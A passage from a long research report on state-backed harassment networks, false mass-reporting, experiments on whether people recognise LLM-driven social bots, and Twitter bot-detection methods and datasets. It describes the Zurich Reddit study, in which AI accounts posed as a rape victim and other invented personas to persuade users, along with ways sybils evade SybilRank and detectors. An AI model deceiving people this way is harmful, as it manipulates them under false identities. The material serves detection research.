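| Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li" | Harassment of his X account | An account that sent nine hostile replies in January 2025 and joined the Takaichi campaign that November |
| More than 20 dissidents | A website that published their personal details | A site with the same name, which OpenAI had exposed in 2024 |
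| Sanae Takaichi | A set of hashtags attacking her | One of the hashtags, in small numbers, from late October 2025 |

The Takaichi hashtag is the strongest match. This rare phrase appeared on several sites at about the time of the user's report, posted by accounts most of which were created in the same weeks. Someone with no part in the campaign would have had trouble describing it. The false obituary is weaker evidence about this user, because the press had covered it two years earlier and an official could take credit for something he had read about. OpenAI says it can't attribute the funeral-committee account to any specific operation. The user's word is the only evidence for the 50 accounts and the violent images. Outsiders couldn't have seen the direct messages or the false reports.

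People also exaggerate in status reports, but the general picture doesn't depend on this one user. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using false social media accounts to harass and threaten dissidents living in the United States, and Meta tied a long-running network of such accounts to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI added an inside description, although CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that it came from a single ChatGPT account.

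### False reports and false doubles

Hui Bo's case shows how false reporting works as harassment. He said operators insulted him until he argued back, then reported his replies thousands of times as violations of X's rules. A moderator who looked only at a reply might find a real violation, even though the report was part of an attack on Hui Bo.

The user claimed that X restricted Hui's account because of the reports. When OpenAI looked on 29 November 2025, the account was restricted, and a search for his name returned imitation accounts with his picture instead. Some of them listed an email address and a phone number that his own profile didn't give. On Bluesky, OpenAI found five more accounts in his likeness, all created on the same day in December 2024. The user had described creating such accounts as a way to take the names of leading dissidents before they moved there. These findings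 don't prove that the reports caused the restriction, since X could have had another reason.

The user also said that some false reports included AI-generated "screenshots" of the supposed offence, and quoted an official as saying that operators had sent a platform forged American county court documents in the hope of a takedown. The official admitted that they hadn't followed through on this attempt.

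These tactics get the platform to harm the target, as Twitter did when it restricted Cox. They are probably harder to detect than a flood of retweets. A false report never appears on anyone's timeline, so a researcher who collects public posts will miss it, and the target may learn of it only from a notice that the account has broken the rules. A person can also file a false report from an ordinary account.

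### Large staff, small audience

According to one report the user wanted help with, there were 300 operators in a single province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the reports described thousands of accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI couldn't check these figures, but it considered the operation large and well funded.

The unit's audience was tiny. The user recorded that it had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments. These figures are also the user's own, not OpenAI's, but an official has little reason to invent a failure. OpenAI also saw small audiences for the posts it found. The Takaichi videos on YouTube had at most four views each, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had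 108.

These results are dismal for propaganda but matter much less for harassment, because an image sent to one person needs only that person to see it, and a false report needs only a moderator to read it. The bots of 2017 had no real audience either. Researchers commonly judge influence campaigns by counts of shares and views, so they can rate an operation as harmless while it is making somebody's life miserable.

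The user claimed in the reports that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI advises taking these claims seriously, but found that Hui, Li and the pro-Taiwan account were all still active at the end of November 2025. These three are not a fair sample, because they were prominent enough to be named in the reports, and a critic who had deleted an account and gone silent would have been much harder to find.

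### Why a test for automation could miss it

People ran this operation. According to the user's reports, AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and at least one provincial team had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but the posts it traced didn't appear to come from its own models. CyberScoop concluded that most of the groups in OpenAI's report used AI in limited ways to strengthen existing operations.

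A detector that looks for signs of a program would find few here. If the unit with 50,000 posts was the province's team of 300, each operator had made about 170 posts, a manageable number for someone paid to do it. Operators could post during working hours and reply to what a dissident had actually written. The detector would correctly classify their accounts as run by people and so miss the sybils.

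Investigators uncovered the operation's coordination by comparing accounts with one another. Accounts created within days of each other posted the same memes under the same odd hashtag. When the operators switched to a more idiomatic version of the phrase in November, a YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions. The account that had insulted Li in January reappeared with the Takaichi hashtag ten months later. Examining any single account for robotic habits would not have revealed these links.

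Some staff who run such accounts are trying to automate the work, though. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another group, probably employees of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li, and it refused to produce personal attacks on him. They also asked it for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms automatically. Such code would turn an account run by a person into a hybrid, run partly by software.

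By October 2026, Iran, China and groups in Israel had run campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened the false accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated them with very little human help, according to American officials and security researchers cited in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). The officials called the campaigns crude. The campaigns aimed to sway political opinion rather than harass individuals, but such agents could also be used to harass people. An operation that now needs 300 people might need far fewer if it used such agents, though tests for automation might also detect it more easily.

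### What the abuse does to people

The attack frightened the ProPublica reporters and disrupted their work. When their email stopped working, Kirchner said she was "intensely relieved" that the messages had stopped, while Angwin worried about what she was missing. Two months later their jobs were largely back to normal, and Angwin wrote that they had no intention of dropping the subject. Their employer had a technical team to support them. The journalist Yael Grauer told researchers at the Freedom of the Press Foundation that it helps a lot when editors answer a writer's harassers so that the writer doesn't have to. The researchers also found that online mobs are sometimes the work of a state, or of bots that a single actor controls. They list trauma, self-censorship and burnout among the consequences for journalists.

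Survey evidence covers online abuse in general. Researchers surveyed 641 people from 119 countries in 2025 for *Tipping point*, a UN Women report on violence against women in public life. Forty-one per cent said they censored themselves on social media (Global Issues, *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI*, 2026), as did 45 per cent of journalists and media workers (UN Women, *‘The goal is silence’*, 2026). One in four women journalists reported anxiety or depression connected with the abuse (UN Women, *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*, 2026). Many respondents had withdrawn from public engagement or held back in their professional work (Media Rights Agenda, *New Global Report Warns of Growing AI-Driven Online Violence Against Women Journalists*).

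In a UNESCO survey of 625 women journalists in 2020, 30 per cent reported censoring themselves. The increase since then may be real, but the two surveys reached different people, and those whom abuse had already driven out of public life were less likely to answer either. The figures also don't show how much of the harm comes from false accounts, let alone automated ones, and respondents often couldn't know. Angwin, who had covered technology for more than two decades, couldn't tell whether the accounts harassing her were programs.

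A target may care more about who is behind the accounts. The ChatGPT user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and then circulated photographs of the posters online. Chinese operators also supposedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI couldn't verify either story. But a dissident who has heard such stories has reason to take an anonymous insult more seriously than its wording suggests, especially if they still have family in China.

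## Do people notice? A social bot contest, a Mastodon experiment and the Reddit experiment of 2025

Someone who is harassed online, as Julia Angwin was, often can't find out whether a program was responsible. In an experiment, the researchers know which accounts are bots, so they can count how often other people guess correctly. People who know bots are present mostly do only a little better than chance. People who aren't warned often reply to bots, and some say the account changed their mind, but this doesn't prove they thought it was a person. The bots in the main experiments all chatted or argued, but didn't threaten or insult anyone.

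### The Socialbots contest of 2011

In early 2011, a group called the Web Ecology Project had three teams build bots to attract the attention of the same 500 Twitter users. The targets were all interested in cats and did not know about the contest. The bots ran for two weeks without human help, apart from one day in the middle when the teams could rewrite their code. A bot earned one point for each target who followed it and three points each time a target replied to it, mentioned it or retweeted it (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, 2012, *When social bots attack*).

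*Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, includes an account by two pseudonymous members of the winning team. Their bot, James M. Titus, was supposedly a 24-year-old New Zealander who loved cats. It followed all 500 targets, posted cat photos from Flickr on a blog, and every couple of hours tweeted a vague rant or a note about its day from a prepared list. In the second week it also sent targets random questions and answered every reply with a stock phrase such as "right on baby!" or "sweet as". It waited a couple of hours before each answer because the team thought a delay would help explain why the answers were slightly off. Some conversations lasted half a dozen exchanges.

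| Bot | Targets who followed it | Replies, mentions and retweets | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| James M. Titus | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| sarahbalham | 119 | 17 | 170 |

The other two teams had tried to make their bots behave more realistically and lost badly. The winners thought Twitter's very short messages hid a lot of odd behaviour, and people relaxed because James wasn't selling anything.

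Altogether 202 of the 500 targets interacted with a bot at least once, but this doesn't show that the bots fooled all of them. Eighty-seven first did so on the second day, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that some had set their accounts to follow back automatically. Teams also earned points from suspicious targets. A target who told a bot they had seen through it was worth three points, the same as one who enjoyed the chat. When a rival team used an account called @botcops to warn the targets about James, the winners gained more points from users asking James whether he was a bot than they lost from users unfollowing him. The contest therefore measured how well a bot could get a reaction, which is still relevant to abuse because a hostile bot can upset someone who knows it is a bot.

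A friend request is a somewhat better test of trust. In the same article, Yazan Boshmaf and three colleagues describe running 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. Users accepted 3,055 of the bots' 8,570 requests (36 per cent), and up to 80 per cent when they had friends in common with the bot. Accepting was a risk because it let the bot see birth dates, addresses and phone numbers that were hidden from strangers. But some people accept almost anyone, and the users with the most friends were the least selective.

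### What makes people suspect a bot

In another influence contest, held in 2014, teams ran 39 Twitter bots to counter misinformation from anti-vaccine activists. For a more direct test, Appling and Briscoe (2017), in *The Perception of Social Bots by Human and Machine*, mixed these bots with 39 human accounts and showed them to 209 people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants saw a screenshot of each profile with ten of its tweets and decided whether the account was human.

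They were right 51 per cent of the time, and they called only 22 per cent of the accounts bots. If they saw as many bots as people, these figures imply that they flagged about 23 per cent of the bots and 21 per cent of the humans, so they were hardly more likely to suspect a bot than a person. (The two rates have to average 22 and differ by 2.) This raises some doubt about labelled collections of accounts that researchers build by having people look at profiles, although careful labellers usually see more than a screenshot.

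A classifier that used only features visible to the participants reached 73 per cent. It gave most weight to whether the profile contained a link, followed by the number of tweets and the number of followers. The participants also relied on the follower count, along with the screen name, the profile description and whether the tweets sounded human. In a second study, with about 9,600 judgements of 3,200 accounts, the tweets mattered far more than anything else people looked at, and profile photos mattered little.

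Many participants took negative tweets as a sign that a person had written them. One wrote, "Definitely a real person, he makes very angry posts." If other readers reason the same way, an abusive bot might pass as a person more easily than a polite one. Appling and Briscoe did not test this, and none of the 39 bots had been built to abuse people.

Finding the same bots was much easier for specialists. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-week competition in 2015 in which six teams searched for the 39 bots among 7,038 accounts. Five teams found all of them and the sixth found 38. The University of Southern California's team found all 39 without a wrong guess. Unlike ordinary users, the teams could compare thousands of accounts over time and learned immediately whether each guess was right. The winning team identified its first four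 bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand, then looked for others that resembled them or had links to them, which someone who sees a single profile can't do.

### LLMs Among Us

The bots in these contests wrote with stock phrases and other simple methods. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) used language models instead. Over three rounds of four days each, 26 students discussed world politics with each other and with bots on a private Mastodon server. Some students took part in two rounds, so the researchers collected 36 survey forms.

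The researchers wrote ten personas and ran each on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2, making 30 bots. All three models are now several generations old. Most of the personas were based on real deceptive accounts, such as Jenna Abrams, a supposed freelance journalist invented by Russian intelligence. Several American news outlets had picked up her stories. The students also received personas, worded the same way as the bots' instructions, and had to stay in character. All the accounts had names like "User1", with no photo or biography.

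The students knew that some accounts were bots but not how many. At the end of a round, each student got a list of half the accounts and ticked those they believed were bots. They could reread the discussions while they did so. They judged 42 per cent of the accounts correctly.

That looks worse than tossing a coin, but a coin is a poor comparison here because most of the accounts were bots. The published figures imply that an average form looked like this:

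| | Ticked as a bot | Left unticked |
|---|---|---|
| **15 bots** | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| **6 students** | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The average student correctly ticked 3.4 bots and left 5.5 students unticked, which makes 8.9 correct answers out of 21, or 42 per cent. Ticking every name would have scored 71 per cent, and ticking none would have scored 29 per cent. The fairest comparison is with ticking four names at random, about as many as the students ticked, which would score about 37 per cent.

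The students did slightly better than guessing. They ticked 23 per cent of the bots and 9 per cent of their fellow students. Their main error was to tick too few names, and they had no reason to expect that more than two-thirds of the accounts would be bots. An unticked name also counted as a judgement that the account was human, even if the student had no opinion or couldn't remember the account. The students did miss most of the bots, as the researchers found, but they may not have believed that all of those bots were people.

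The setting also differed from ordinary social media, where users can look at photos, biographies and old posts, and don't normally have to compare a bot with a student following the bot's script. On the other hand, these bots had no memory of earlier conversations, which a better-built bot would have.

Students spotted between 21 and 25 per cent of each model's bots, so the choice of model made little difference. The persona mattered much more. The easiest to recognise was a cheerful, humorous influencer, with an F1 of 59 per cent, while two women with political opinions scored only 13 per cent. The instructions for one of these women allowed her to be aggressive, but this is weak evidence that anger looks human. Another aggressive persona was not among the hardest to spot, and ten personas are too few to separate the effect of aggression from that of the other traits in their descriptions.

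Students said they had suspected accounts that repeated the same rigid structure in perfect grammar, used too many emojis and hashtags, or chose odd words and analogies. An operator could try to remove most of these signs by changing the chatbot's instructions.

The same group then showed threads from the experiment to 1,095 people online, who could read the posts but not reply. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 42 per cent of judgements were correct, the same share as in the first experiment. Each participant sorted two sets of five replies. Fifty-four people got one whole set right and two got both. If all 1,095 had tossed coins, about 66 would have got one set right and one would have got both.

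These participants felt less comfortable with the posts they believed came from bots. The researchers interpret this as an "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human, and conclude that readers can sense a bot even when they are bad at identifying one. The evidence for this is weak because participants rated their comfort after deciding which posts came from bots, so the decision itself may have caused their unease.

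### Tests with newer models

More recent studies use better models and mostly fairer comparisons. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people judged whether single tweets were written by a human or a language model. Slightly more than half were by humans. People were right 61 per cent of the time when the model was an ordinary one, and 54 per cent when it had been fine-tuned for the task. An operator who fine-tunes a model on suitable posts can therefore remove most of readers' small advantage over guessing.

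In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared a whole Reddit discussion with one generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, because a model has more chances to contradict itself or drift off topic. But length made no significant difference in the statistics published with the journal version, by Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2026). The same statistics imply that people chose correctly about two times in three with GPT-4o, but only a little more than half the time with Llama. Choosing between two discussions when one must be fake is easier than judging a single account that may well be genuine.

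*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a similar result for news articles. Its 1,054 participants could not reliably tell text written by six models from human writing. Their accuracy also fell after about 30 articles in a row, which suggests that people get worse at spotting bots as they scroll through a long feed.

Practice may help people spot bots. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to pick out bots in a live group chat and became more accurate with repeated exposure. They considered wording, social behaviour, and the fact that a bot has no body or life outside the chat. Users of real platforms benefit less from practice because they rarely find out whether their suspicions were right.

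Generated replies still differ from human ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a trained classifier told the two apart at least 85 per cent of the time for every model tested, on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The classifier was least accurate on X. Readers evidently miss patterns that a program can find, at least when it has been trained on examples of the same model's writing.

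### The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

Everyone in these later studies knew they were looking for machines. In contrast, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling the forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

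The team created 34 accounts. Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of them, leaving 13. The shadowbanned accounts could still post, but other users no longer saw what they wrote. The accounts claimed identities to suit the argument. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

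The researchers wanted to measure persuasion. On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Replies tailored to the individual poster did best.

The Reddit experiment is the closest of the three cases to what happens on a real platform, because the users hadn't been told to look for bots. But nobody asked them what they thought the accounts were. A delta records only that an argument worked, and a good argument about taxes works no matter who wrote it. A reply that begins with the writer's own experience of rape, however, loses most of its force if the reader doesn't believe a person wrote it. The total of 137 deltas doesn't separate these two kinds of reply.

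The moderators did not know about the accounts at the time, and no user is known to have exposed them. This is weak evidence that everyone was fooled, because on a forum with strict rules about civility, a user who suspected a bot might have moved on without saying so. *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025) adds that many of the forum's other posters are probably bots too, so some of the users the accounts persuaded may not have been human. Reddit's spam filters stopped most of the accounts, although they may well have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than their prose.

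People also helped these bots pass. The researchers read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful, which gave them a chance to catch obvious blunders. The accounts together posted only about 15 comments a day, so they avoided the high volume that had helped expose GPT-4chan's first bot.

A target of harassment would also read more suspiciously than someone who has asked strangers for counter-arguments. A person who gets a threat has good reason to check the sender's profile, read its other posts or run the account through a tool such as Botometer. They may still misjudge whether it is a bot, but the Reddit result can't be applied to them.

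### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that the study could not have worked if the accounts had admitted to using AI. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), points to the danger that malicious actors will use such programs to manipulate public opinion.

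The moderators replied that the team could have asked them first. They had helped other researchers before, and OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving any users. That method is more considerate, but it can't show how users would react to a new comment. The researchers' point about disclosure is therefore partly right, but it doesn't explain why they needed to invent a rape victim or why they couldn't have consulted the moderators in confidence.

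The moderators complained to the University of Zurich and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, an ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university said that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate, since the study yielded important insights and the risks, including trauma, were "minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

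Reddit banned all the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team, 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, the researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, objected out of concern for the forum's future. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Such distrust also hurts genuine users. After the announcement, a real survivor of sexual assault who described the experience on r/changemyview had to expect that some readers would think a bot had made it up.

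## Labelled collections of accounts: the Twitter sybil corpus of 2016 and its successors

In the Mastodon and Reddit experiments, the researchers knew which accounts were bots because they had created them. Researchers trying to detect other people's bots have no such list, so they usually collect thousands of accounts, label each one as a person or a bot, and train a classifier on the result. Alarifi and colleagues did this for Twitter in 2016, and others have since built much larger collections. Classifiers often score close to 100 per cent on these collections, but a 2023 audit found that this was mostly because the collections are easier than the real task.

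### Finding sybils by their friendships

An older approach, which SybilGuard also took, needs hardly any labelled accounts because it relies on sybils having few friends among real users. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* describes one of the best-developed versions, SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed for networks where both sides must agree to a friendship.

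The network's staff first check a few accounts by hand and choose some real users as "trust seeds". SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds and then passes it along friendships in rounds. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends and keeps only what its friends send back. The trust of account *v* after round *i* is therefore

T_i(v) = sum over friends u of v of T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u),

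where deg(u) is the number of friends that *u* has. SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. The accounts at the bottom are the most suspicious.

The process must stop early because, after enough rounds, every account, real or sybil, holds trust in proportion to its number of friends. If only a few friendships lead from real users to sybils, trust reaches the sybils slowly, so most of it is still with real users when the process stops.

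Suppose four real users, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, are all friends with one another, and so are four sybils, W, X, Y and Z. Dan has accepted a friend request from W, which is the only link between the groups. Ana is the seed and starts with 432 units of trust, a number chosen to avoid fractions. With eight accounts, log n (to base 2) gives three rounds.

| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 trust per friend |
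|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 432 | 0 | 132 | 80 | 26.7 |
| Ben and Cleo, each | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 144 | 96 | 109 | 27.3 |
| W | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 6.0 |
| X, Y and Z, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.0 |

The lowest-ranked real user has 26.7 and the highest-ranked sybil has 6.0, so the ranking separates the two groups perfectly. If the rounds continued, everyone would end up with about 16.6 per friend and the ranking would be useless.

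Now suppose each of the other three sybils also befriends a real user: X befriends Cleo, Y befriends Ben, and Z befriends Ana. Everyone then has four friends. After three rounds, the sybil Z ties for first place with Ben, Cleo and Dan, at 16.9 per friend. Ana, whom the staff personally checked, ties for last with the sybils W, X and Y, at 10.1.

This happens because an account's score, meaning its trust per friend, is the average of its friends' scores in the previous round, as dividing both sides of the formula by deg(v) shows. A sybil that is friends mainly with other sybils gets a low score because their scores are low, but one whose friends are all real users gets the average of those users' scores, and nothing in the ranking distinguishes it from them.

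Cao and colleagues proved that if an attacker makes g friendships with randomly chosen real users in a well-connected network, the number of sybils that outrank real users grows no faster than g × log n. An attacker who wants to hide many sybils must therefore befriend many real users. In a simulation with 10,000 Facebook users, 5,000 sybils and 1,500 such friendships, a random real user outranked a random sybil only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

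### Two networks, two results

SybilRank did well on Tuenti, then the leading social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Cao and colleagues ran it on a copy of the network from August 2011 and checked samples of the ranking by hand. About 90 per cent of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Until then, Tuenti's 14 moderators had relied on reports from users, and only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to 10, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share of them SybilRank missed.

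The method would probably have failed on Renren, where Yang and colleagues had found that most sybils had no sybil friends. Even where sybils were connected to one another, every group had more links to real users than internal ones. The largest group contained 63,541 sybils, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with real users, or roughly 155 real friends each. The internal links were mostly accidental, because operators' tools looked for popular users to befriend and some of those users were other sybils.

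Cao and colleagues replied that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, so each fake account had at least one friend, the account that invited it. They also pointed out that SybilRank doesn't need sybils to be friends with one another, only to have few friends who are real users. That is correct, but the Renren sybils had many friends who were real users.

Renren identified sybils by their behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that these accounts sent friend requests much faster than ordinary users, and that a limit of 40 an hour would catch about 70 per cent of them without flagging any real users. The sybils' friends also rarely knew each other, because the operators befriended unconnected strangers. Using simple limits on such measures, the team's detector identified 98.7 per cent of 1,000 known sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of 1,000 normal users. Renren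 used a version of it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

Sybils can evade graph-based defences by befriending real users, and later graph methods tried to correct for this by adding information about how real users react. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) proposed also using negative feedback from users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a system, tested on Facebook's network, that uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real accounts. It can judge new accounts that have sent only a few requests. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank.

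These methods are poorly suited to detecting harassment accounts on Twitter. Users there can follow someone without that person's agreement, so a follow is weaker evidence of trust than a friendship on Tuenti. An abusive account also needs no followers to reply to a stranger's post. SybilRank would give such an account no trust, but it would also give none to a real new user with no connections. Cao and colleagues therefore had to leave very recent users out of the ranking.

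### The corpus of 2016

Alarifi and colleagues started from the same objection, that most sybils on sites such as Twitter and Facebook had already mixed with real users, so they studied the accounts themselves. They compared existing detection methods, collected Twitter accounts, and labelled each one by hand as human, bot or hybrid. They examined which features distinguished the types of sybil and used those features in a classifier, which they also built into a browser plug-in.

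The study's abstract describes these steps but gives no figures. It omits the size of the corpus, how the team found the accounts, how many people judged each one, and how much a program had to post before an account counted as a hybrid. It also omits the list of features, the type of classifier and the results. These details matter because a classifier that is right about 95 per cent of accounts would be impressive on a random sample of Twitter, but much less so on a collection of obvious spammers and celebrities.

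Alarifi and colleagues hoped that other researchers would use the corpus for their own measurements. The two largest later comparisons of Twitter data didn't use it, so it had little influence as a shared benchmark.

The third label in the 2016 corpus was a good idea, but the best-known later collections dropped it. *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, by Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, reports that an earlier classifier by Chu and colleagues sorted the Twitter accounts it examined into humans, hybrids and bots in the ratio 5:4:1. If that is even roughly right, a collection with only two labels has to put about four in ten accounts into a class that doesn't quite fit them.

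Gilani and colleagues used two labels. Four computer scientists, all active Twitter users, judged each of 3,536 accounts from April 2016, and the majority decided the label. On average, any two of them agreed on 89 per cent of accounts. They labelled 24 of the 50 accounts with the most followers as automated, although some of these may well have been hybrids. The high agreement is reassuring, but the labels could still be wrong, because all four judges had the same written guidelines and could make the same mistakes.

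### Cresci-2017

Most later work has used other collections. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces the modern wave of research to Cresci-2017, a collection of 3,474 human accounts and about 10,900 bots. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues introduced it in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), where they argued that a new generation of spam bots had come to look like people.

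The team discovered the first group of these "social spambots" during a mayoral election in Rome. A marketing firm working for one candidate ran almost 1,000 automated accounts with stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and some real people tried to talk to them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes. A second group promoted a mobile app for hiring artists, and a third advertised products on Amazon. The rest of the bots were simpler. Some spread scam links or job offers, and 3,351 were fake followers that the team had bought from three online shops.

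Cresci and colleagues labelled the social spambots by comparing every suspicious account with all the others. Labellers normally look at accounts one at a time, but each account in the Rome group looked convincing by itself. The comparison also cleared many suspects, since only about half of the accounts that had retweeted the candidate turned out to be bots.

To find human accounts, the team sent random Twitter users a simple question in ordinary language. They counted everyone who answered sensibly as human and discarded the rest.

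They then checked which accounts Twitter itself had removed over the years:

| Group | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Human accounts | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Rome election bots | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| App promotion bots | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Amazon spam bots | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Scam-link bots | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |

Twitter had removed nearly all the crude scammers but hardly any social spambots. This is decent evidence that the new bots were harder to detect, although Twitter may also have cared less about accounts that advertised an app than about accounts that stole money.

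Cresci and colleagues also paid people through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge 4,428 of the accounts. They accepted only Twitter users who answered more than 70 per cent of the hidden test questions correctly, and at least three people judged each account. The team concluded that neither people, Twitter nor the leading detection programs could accurately detect the social spambots. This adds to the doubt that Appling and Briscoe's study raised about labels from people who look at one profile at a time. If such labellers mistake the better bots for humans, a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same.

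### TwiBot-22

By 2022 researchers wanted more accounts than anyone could label by hand. In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) presented a collection of one million Twitter users, 860,057 labelled "human" and 139,943 labelled "bot". The collection also includes 88 million tweets and records of who followed, liked, mentioned or retweeted whom.

The team began with the Twitter account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and worked outwards through its followers and the accounts it followed. At each step they chose neighbours that differed in traits such as follower count, number of tweets and account age. This makes the collection more varied than one drawn from a single election or spam campaign could be, but it still samples only the part of Twitter that can be reached from a machine-learning conference.

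Seventeen members of the research group labelled 1,000 of the users, with five people judging each account. Programs labelled the other 999,000. Feng and colleagues wrote eight simple rules, such as checks for spam keywords, and trained seven classifiers on 800 of the hand-labelled accounts. They discarded each classifier's least certain predictions, combined the rest with the rules' results using a system that estimates how reliable each rule and classifier is, and trained a final program on the combined labels.

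The final labels matched the experts' on 90.5 per cent of the 200 accounts held back as a test. Feng and colleagues compare this with a standard of 80 per cent for their previous collection, TwiBot-20. But the published scores of several detectors on the 1,000 accounts the experts labelled imply that only about 11 per cent were bots, so a program that labelled every account human would have agreed with the experts about 89 per cent of the time.

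The labels also depend on which classifiers voted. When the team repeated the process without one of them, up to 9.5 per cent of the labels changed. Leaving out another changed about 50,000 labels from bot to human, more than a third of all the bot labels.

Feng and colleagues then tested 35 detection methods on TwiBot-22 and eight older collections. The best accuracy on TwiBot-22 was 79.7 per cent, and a different method had the best F1, 58.7 per cent. Accuracy alone would again have been misleading, because a detector that looked only at usernames reached 70.6 per cent accuracy but correctly identified almost no bots, with an F1 of 0.5 per cent.

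The five most accurate methods all used the connections between accounts. Most were graph neural networks, which combine an account's features with those of the accounts it is connected to and learn from labelled examples which combinations suggest a bot. Unlike SybilRank, they don't have to assume that sybils have few real friends. When the researchers removed the network part from BotRGCN, the most accurate method, its F1 fell from 57.5 to 41.2 per cent. Connections evidently still help identify bots even if sybils mix with real users.

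This comparison is flawed, however, because three of the seven classifiers that helped to produce the labels were graph neural networks, and one used the same kind of network as BotRGCN. A method can therefore score well by making the same mistakes as similar classifiers used in the labelling. Scores on the experts' own labels are a better guide, although there are only 1,000 of these labels. On them, BotRGCN found 56 per cent of the bots, and 80 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots. A simpler classifier without network information found only 34 per cent of the bots, so BotRGCN's advantage seems to be real.

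### The audit of 2023

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, asked whether high scores on the standard collections meant that anyone could detect bots on Twitter. They used shallow decision trees, simple classifiers that sort accounts with at most four yes/no questions, such as whether an account has more than a certain number of followers. If a few questions work nearly as well as a large neural network, the collection can't be very difficult to classify.

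In the Cresci-2017 dataset, a single question was enough to label 98 per cent of accounts correctly. One such question was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", since the accounts that had were human.

Cresci and colleagues took their human accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program looked for people who tweeted about an earthquake and asked them about their situation. People who replied went into the collection as confirmed humans. The bots came from other sources and promoted a candidate, an app or Amazon products. A classifier trained on this collection can therefore score almost perfectly by learning who took part in the earthquake project, which is useless for finding bots elsewhere.

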